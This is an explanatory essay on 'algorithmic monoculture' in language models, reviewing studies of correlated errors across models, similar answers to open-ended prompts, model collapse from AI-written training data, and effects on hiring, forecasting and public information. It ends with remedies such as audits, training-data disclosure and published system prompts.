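The connection between two models isn't always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both failed on about 22% of the 14,042 questions. They gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of those roughly 3,100 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced relationship between the two. Two models built separately would be very unlikely to match so closely, so one may derive from the other, or the leaderboard may contain a mistake.

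Models from different developers can still share training text, because anyone can download web collections such as CulturaX and FineWeb. Some developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites several studies in which the new model inherits the old one's lack of variety and makes it worse. Because the leading developers keep their training text private, researchers have to look for signs of overlap in the models' answers.

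### When agreement is a problem

If three people ask three different chatbots for the capital of Australia and all three chatbots answer Canberra, the agreement is good. If they all answer Sydney, each wrong answer seems to confirm the others. If the three people ask how to reduce poverty and every chatbot recommends retraining workers, the answers may contain no errors, but all three people have seen the same view when several are defensible.

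Similar answers can be harmless even when a question is open-ended. Someone who needs a thank-you note loses nothing if a stranger gets a similar one.

The overall rate of agreement mixes these cases. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, because both will be right that often. Measuring harmful agreement therefore requires one test for shared errors and another for open questions.

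### How often wrong models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues counted only the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and checked whether the models picked the same wrong option. On HELM each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most questions on the other leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, have nine wrong options.

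| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer observed | 60% | 42% |

On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The study's formula predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they will give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%. People mostly use the more accurate models, so the average for all pairs may understate how often the models they use make the same errors.

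The models are from 2025 or earlier, and a multiple-choice test supplies the wrong answers for them to choose from. But models also make the same errors without such options. In Churilov's study, all five models invented the same 104 software package names.

The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions, which matters to someone seeking a second opinion. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 10% of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so they share a wrong answer on 0.6% and a right answer on 81%. When they agree, they are wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 6%, they share a wrong answer on 3.6% and a right answer on 86%. When they agree, they are then wrong about 4% of the time. The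 second opinion still helps, since one chatbot alone is wrong 10% of the time, but the answers they agree on are wrong more than five times as often as they would be if the failures were independent.

Using one model to check another can miss errors that both make. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each of several developers grade the other models, treating its own answers as correct. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was especially large for models from the grader's own company.

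### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that models can agree more often than chance predicts without having anything in common, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are attractive to everyone. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one it criticises.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, so each scores 60% overall. They will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. An estimate based only on their overall scores would be 52%, with both right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from differences in the questions' difficulty.

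Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right as

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

where *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. They treated every answer option as an item, so the method could also allow for a wrong option that tempts most models. They then measured how much agreement was left over. On the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for difficulty removed most of the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

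This correction can remove too much, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because a question that all of those models miss looks hard when there are no others to compare them with. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's became visible. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

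They concluded that some monoculture remains among the Hugging Face models. These models fell into two groups that matched their families and contributors better than their accuracy or strongest subjects. The HELM models were too similar in ability to settle the question.

The objection weakens the claim that shared construction causes the shared errors, but it doesn't change the observed rates of 60% and 42%. A person who gets the same wrong answer from two chatbots is misled whether the cause is a common training text or a tempting question. The cause does matter for the remedy, because if tempting questions are responsible, a new chatbot from an independent developer would probably make many of the same mistakes.

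### How alike answers to open questions are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with many acceptable answers. They collected 26,070 such requests from WildChat, a public set of real chatbot conversations, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of the requests. Each model answered each request 50 times.

To compare answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

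similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Texts with the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

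An average similarity of 0.71 between two rival models does not prove that they have the same ideas. Two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using the original study's responses from 43 of its models. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

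Pairs in the original study were still more alike than pairs with different ideas. In that study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting intended to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

Counting how often an idea appears gives a clearer result than similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of the responses they re-examined and weaving in only 3%. In 750 responses from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in 80.5%. The critics were right that two clusters described the responses poorly, but the responses still varied little, with more than 80% sharing one idea. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the critics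 tried.

Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might use it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a chatbot had written most of them. In 2025, Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people and found that the models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike. This supports the main claim of *Artificial Hivemind*, although the two studies used different tasks.

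Users can get somewhat more variety by changing the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Whether the likeness begins in pretraining

Post-training may help make answers alike, because it rewards those that raters or scoring models prefer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a set of answers and found that scoring models matched the average human rating less well when people considered the answers about equally good. Training with a scoring model could therefore push a chatbot towards one answer even when people would like several equally well.

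Fortier and colleagues found that most of the similarity between answers appears before models are trained with preferences or automatic rewards. They gave the same 100 requests to two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model only learns from example answers, and later stages added little.

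To test whether the training examples were responsible, the researchers trained a small Llama model on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. It still came to use one metaphor more than others for most of the five topics tested. Adding one example of the metaphor it already used most for a topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, while adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no effect.

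The favourite metaphors also appeared in base models. Llama's base model produced varied comparisons when given "Here is a metaphor about time" to continue, but when "Sure! Happy to help." came first, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The base models of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared time to a thief, in 85% and 76% of cases. A model can therefore be very repetitive and still differ from other models, although all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

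Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. That claim is too strong, because an implausible metaphor did take hold in their own experiments when they repeated it five to seven times. Post-training also determines which mode users encounter, because the base model's answers stopped varying once the prompt resembled an assistant's reply. The experiments cover only metaphors and small models, so they can't show whether political or medical answers narrow in the same way.

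### Which ideas become rarer

A similarity score doesn't show which ideas disappear. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of eight open model families on climate change. The study asked for the best or most promising solution in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often, but were less likely to mention nuclear energy, social and political approaches, or alternative economic systems. Four commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5, were an exception on nuclear energy but otherwise mostly followed the same pattern. On poverty and homelessness, post-training favoured retraining workers and a universal basic income over reforms to renting and pensions.

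The paper describes renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in answers from large post-trained models than in those from small base models, but this figure is an odds ratio of about 45. If a small base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, its odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, so the large post-trained model would mention it in 83% of its answers, about eight times as many.

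Some of the narrowing also follows from the prompts, which asked for one solution in a sentence. A model that follows instructions well will name its first choice and stop, while a base model may go on to give several. Peter and colleagues accept that a loss of variety can be an improvement if it removes toxic or inaccurate answers. But renting reform is neither toxic nor inaccurate, and a reader who asks for the best solution to homelessness is now less likely to learn that it is an option.

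The researchers also had the four commercial models brainstorm a varied list before choosing an answer. This brought back some of the rarer topics, but the effect was limited. They analysed only the final answers, so ideas that the models listed but didn't choose were left out. Asking for several solutions and counting them all would show whether the models had lost the rarer ideas or just ranked them lower.

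## What happens when many people rely on the same systems: models and population data

Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or when all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so consulting all three is no more accurate than consulting one.

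The table adds a case between these extremes, in which the sources share a single verdict on a question with probability *c* and their verdicts are otherwise independent.

| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Two sources disagree | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| The answer is wrong when two sources agree | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |

Someone who checks one chatbot against another gets a warning only when the two disagree. When *c* is 0.5, they get half as many warnings as they would from independent sources. Asking more chatbots helps only a little. A majority of five independent sources would be wrong 0.9% of the time, but when *c* is 0.5, a majority of chatbots would be wrong at least 5% of the time, however many the person asks.

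All six models in the ISD election audit made the same mistake about undated postal ballots in Pennsylvania, in English or Spanish. A voter would have learned more from the state's election website than from another chatbot, because any errors on the website would probably have different causes.

### How a better tool can leave a group worse off

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. If each relies on an independent source that is right 80% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than once in a million votes. If they all switch to one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is better informed, but the majority will be wrong in one vote out of ten.

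Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a similar paradox in hiring, which involves no voting. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but would give both firms the same list.

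If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the second name on the list. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would get an independent opinion, and that recruiter's first choice would often still be available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm is better off using it regardless of what the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

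The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm does better with its own recruiter. This follows from the first condition, that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. But the firm would do better still if both firms kept their recruiters because, by the second condition, a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms therefore do worse if they both adopt the algorithm than if they both keep their recruiters, yet a small further improvement makes adopting it each firm's best choice.

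The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the two firms' combined result is about 4% worse. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paradox also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model of these errors, sharing makes no difference, and in another it can help. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

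### The same people failed by every system

An average error rate can hide who bears the errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much errors fall on the same people by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, all three would fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 1%, the measure is 10.

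Researchers trained simple models on US census records to predict people's employment, income and health insurance, and ran similar tests on credit records. Models trained on the same people's records were generally more likely to fail the same individuals than models trained on separate samples, although there were exceptions. Overall accuracy was nearly identical in both cases, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

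Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on one shared model failed the same individuals less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that the shared model's much larger training set kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the smaller dataset.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and language models. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. All the firms used the same job description, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job rather than wrongly rejected.

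Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that missing out on interviews matters much less if the number of jobs is fixed. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Raghavan, who helped start this debate in 2021, now considers monoculture less harmful than its critics think.

### What a second model can't repair

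If one model gets a person's case wrong, a second model might get it right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this happens for models that sort cases into two classes. Some errors come from chance during training, and retraining can remove them. Others occur because the training data lack the relevant cases, so every model trained on those data makes the same errors.

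Suppose one applicant in 10,000 belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual, and the training data contain 10,000 randomly chosen people. The data have a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. In that case, 50 models trained on the data would all lack evidence about it. Doubling the data reduces the chance to about 14%, and reducing it below 1% requires almost five times the original amount. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

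The proof doesn't cover chatbots, but the distinction is useful for them. Asking a chatbot the same question again may expose a guess, but it can't reveal a fact missing from everything the system has learned or retrieved. Asking a rival chatbot that learned from the same pages can't reveal it either.

### From hiring to public information

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox arises because two firms can't hire the same person. Any number of people can use the same correct answer, so this harm doesn't carry over to public information. The reassuring results about hiring don't carry over either, because they depend on a fixed number of jobs, which limits how many people a shared algorithm can exclude. There is no similar limit on how many people can believe the same falsehood.

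One result in Hedden and Raghavan's paper fits public information better. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, such as two treatments for a sore knee. Each person picks whichever has the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, people may stop trying it and never learn that it is better. When they split people into groups with separate records, it was more likely that at least one group would keep trying it. They proved that, over a long enough period, a shared record fails more often than separate ones.

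Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, but they doubt it would be so severe in practice. Platforms such as Google deliberately show some less certain results to learn about them, and some people ignore recommendations.

They also found that one system can outperform many if it pools their information. In their hiring simulations, firms did better with a shared ranking that averaged all their independent estimates than when each used its own. Similarly, a chatbot that consulted many independent sources could inform people better than if each person read a single newspaper. It would lose that advantage if the sources had all copied one report.

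### Whether shared errors have reached human forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models' errors are spreading to people, using Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

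For *k* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ*, averaging reduces random error as much as this number of independent forecasters would:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of such models grows.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. Some of the correlation may therefore come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee. Calculating the same correlation for the human forecasters on the same questions would show how much.

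To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts just before that month with its forecasts after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the truth. After he accounted for the movement towards the truth, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, with a margin of error from 0.3 points away from them to 0.7 points towards them.

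This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. It also used forecasts made about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters could have come to depend on it, and compared them with the answers of later models. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

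Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were similar (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models had learned human mistakes from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the correlation's later drop to −0.28 could easily be due to chance.

### Whether people's writing and views are growing alike

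Controlled experiments have found that AI help makes people's work more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites two of them. In one, AI suggestions moved people's writing towards Western styles. In the other, AI ideas made individual writers more creative but reduced the variety of their work as a group.

Evidence from published work is less clear. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, by 18.9% on one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. This is presented as evidence against homogenization, but these measures describe variety within a text, and papers that each use a wide vocabulary can still resemble one another. Shared four-word phrases, a better sign of resemblance between papers, were about 10% more common in 2021–2025 than in the previous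 decade.

AI may also be continuing an older trend, in which academic writing shows fewer traces of its authors' native languages. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well software could identify those languages from academic papers. The software's accuracy score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points between the earliest and latest periods. Most of the fall came before chatbots, around the time machine translation improved in 2016, and the later fall was too small to distinguish from chance. However, rewriting the papers with a language model did make the authors' native languages harder to identify.

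Work can become more similar in wording without becoming more similar in ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website. The code became more alike in its literal wording, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

For views on public issues, the closest evidence is *DeliberationBench* (2026), in which 4,088 Americans discussed 12 topics with various models. The conversations changed people's beliefs, with no significant overall difference between the models on any topic. If different chatbots move people in the same direction, switching between them won't preserve a range of opinion. But the models may differ in ways too small for the study to detect. The changes also resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue after reading balanced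 material, so people may have been responding to good arguments.

These studies cover scientists, programmers and paid volunteers. None of them follows the general public's writing or opinions over several years.

### When models learn from AI-written text

Developers collect training text from the web, which now includes much text written by earlier models. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi, 2025) cites an estimate by the marketing software company Ahrefs that 74.2% of new web pages contain some AI-generated material. The share of new text written by AI must be lower, since many of those pages are only partly AI-written.

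Training models on text written by earlier models can make rare content disappear. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions an unusual view, and each new model is trained on 1,000 pages written by its predecessor. Even if the predecessor includes the view at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 pages will mention it. If none do, later models can't recover the view from this text.

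Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacements, trained the next version on those, and so on. Later versions predicted real articles less well and produced more errors that the first version would never have made. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance declined only slightly.

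Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new text on the web doesn't replace old text. They trained successive generations of small language models on children's stories. The models got worse with each generation if new AI-written stories replaced the old ones, but not if the researchers added the new stories to everything already collected.

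They also proved this for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the last, the expected error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After ten generations, the multiplier is 10 if new data replaces the old and about 1.55 if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65, and early errors matter less because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

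The reply doesn't establish what happens to rare views, because its main measure is average prediction error, which can stay low while unusual content is lost. In a further test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's stories, so the language experiment didn't start from human writing.

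Researchers now mostly treat model collapse as avoidable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable only when models train solely on AI-written text, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the standard remedy is to keep using human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the right kind of AI-written text can help in the right proportion, although training only on AI-written textbook material gave worse results on other kinds of text.

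*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-generated data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This is compatible with the other findings, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

The public therefore has less reason to worry about complete collapse than about the gradual loss of uncommon material. One chatbot's mistake, once it is on the web, could also spread to competing chatbots.

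### One owner's edit and one owner's correction

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions so that it would give a specific response on a political topic.

Someone made this change on purpose, but a well-meant edit with an unexpected side effect would spread just as fast. A chatbot receives its standing instructions with every conversation, so a few new sentences in them can affect every user at once, with no retraining. People noticed this change within hours because the replies were off topic. They might not have noticed an edit that only changed the emphasis of relevant answers.

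Relying on a few sources of information isn't new. A small number of broadcasters and newspapers once decided much of what a country heard about, and most people now search the web with Google. Peter and colleagues argue that the internet had spread this power among many sites and users, and a few language models could concentrate it again. A search engine at least shows several pages by different authors. Peter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wright and others in which 27 models produced a narrower range of claims than basic web searches.

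A shared system can have a large advantage because one correction reaches everybody. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a question. If they use separate sources that are each wrong 10% of the time and nobody corrects them for 20 days, 2,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all use one chatbot with the same 10% chance of being wrong, and its owner fixes any error within two days, an average of at most 200 people get a wrong answer. If the chatbot does turn out to be wrong, the total is at most 2,000, which is no more than with the separate sources.

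That advantage depends on someone finding the error quickly. Hedden and Raghavan argue that faults are easier to trace when every outcome comes from one algorithm. But people are less likely to notice an error if everyone they know has received the same answer. A correction also reaches only those who ask again, because chatbots don't normally notify people who have already read the wrong answer.

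### Remedies and where they stand

More competing chatbots would limit how many people one owner's edit could reach. This has improved since 2025, as use has spread to more products. Competition does less to prevent shared errors if the competitors train their models on the same text. Cohen and colleagues conclude that adding models without independent data gives a false sense of security. They point out that, in a simple setting, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails. A chatbot company has little reason to try this, because each model would probably be weaker on its own.

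Specialised models are a more practical source of variety. Peter and colleagues found that ClimateGPT, a model trained to answer questions about climate change, helped preserve a broader range of solutions. Such models help only people who know about them and choose to use them.

Outside audits could measure shared failures by reporting which questions every product got wrong. Auditors who test several products already have the data, but most publish a separate score for each product, which doesn't show which errors the products share. These audits are also mostly voluntary and irregular. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, but only of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act became law just before ChatGPT appeared, and it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot qualifies as one of these services.

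Creel and Hellman, whom Hedden and Raghavan cite, proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan expect market forces to prevent some of this dominance, because a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. That incentive is weaker for public information, since a reader who can't tell that the popular chatbot is wrong has no reason to pay for a different one.

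Disclosure is less drastic, and there has been some progress on it. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can show that two models drew on the same large collections, but it isn't detailed enough to explain a particular shared error. After the Grok incident, xAI began publishing the chatbot's standing instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Outsiders can check the published instructions for suspicious edits, but they can't confirm that those are the instructions in use.
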